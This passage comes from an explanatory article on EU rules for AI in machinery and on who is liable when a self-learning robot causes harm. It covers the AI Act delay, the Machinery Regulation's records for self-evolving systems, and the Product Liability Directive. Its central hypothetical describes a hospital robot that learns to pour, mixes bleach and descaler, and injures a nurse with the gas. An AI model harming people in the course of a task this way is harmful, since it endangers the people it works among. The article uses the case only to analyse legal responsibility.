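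Critics think workers will have less protection until August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake, leaving no record of why. It calls the period a "two-year limbo". That is somewhat unfair as a criticism of the decision to move machinery, because the omnibus also delayed the AI Act's own high-risk rules for products until the same date.

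The article also argues that the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to the AI Act's. This is true of data governance and bias, but the regulation does require a record of safety decisions by self-evolving systems. That rule wouldn't apply to the forklift if its detector stopped learning before sale and the disputed term "self-evolving" covers only systems that continue to learn.

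### Who is liable for a skill the robot taught itself

Suppose the supply-room robot mixes bleach and descaler, and the gas injures a nurse. The robot can't be sued, so the nurse would have to claim against the manufacturer, the hospital or someone else who contributed to the accident.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes the nurse's claim against the manufacturer easier if the robot goes on sale after 9 December 2026. The nurse has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. When judging whether it was defective, a court must consider the effect of the robot's ability to keep learning or acquire new features. According to the directive's introduction, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm, so arguing that the robot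 learned the behaviour by itself is a weak defence.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability if the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software or updates within its control, which would usually include a skill it distributed to its fleet. It may still be able to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although EU countries can restrict that defence.

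Responsibility can shift if someone other than the manufacturer changes the robot. The directive treats software as a product, so a company that sells a faulty pouring skill can be liable. A business that substantially modifies the robot outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service can be liable as a manufacturer. The hospital might also be liable for negligence under national law, for example if it ignored alarms about open bottles or stored bleach beside acid after learning that the robot could pour. In the United States, liability would depend mainly on state law about defective products and negligence.

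The nurse's hardest task may be proving what happened. EU courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If a case is technically very complex, they can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the claimant shows that this is likely. The records that the Machinery Regulation requires may be of limited help, because their only purpose is to show a national authority that the robot complied with the safety requirements. They needn't cover why the planner had the robot pick up the second bottle.
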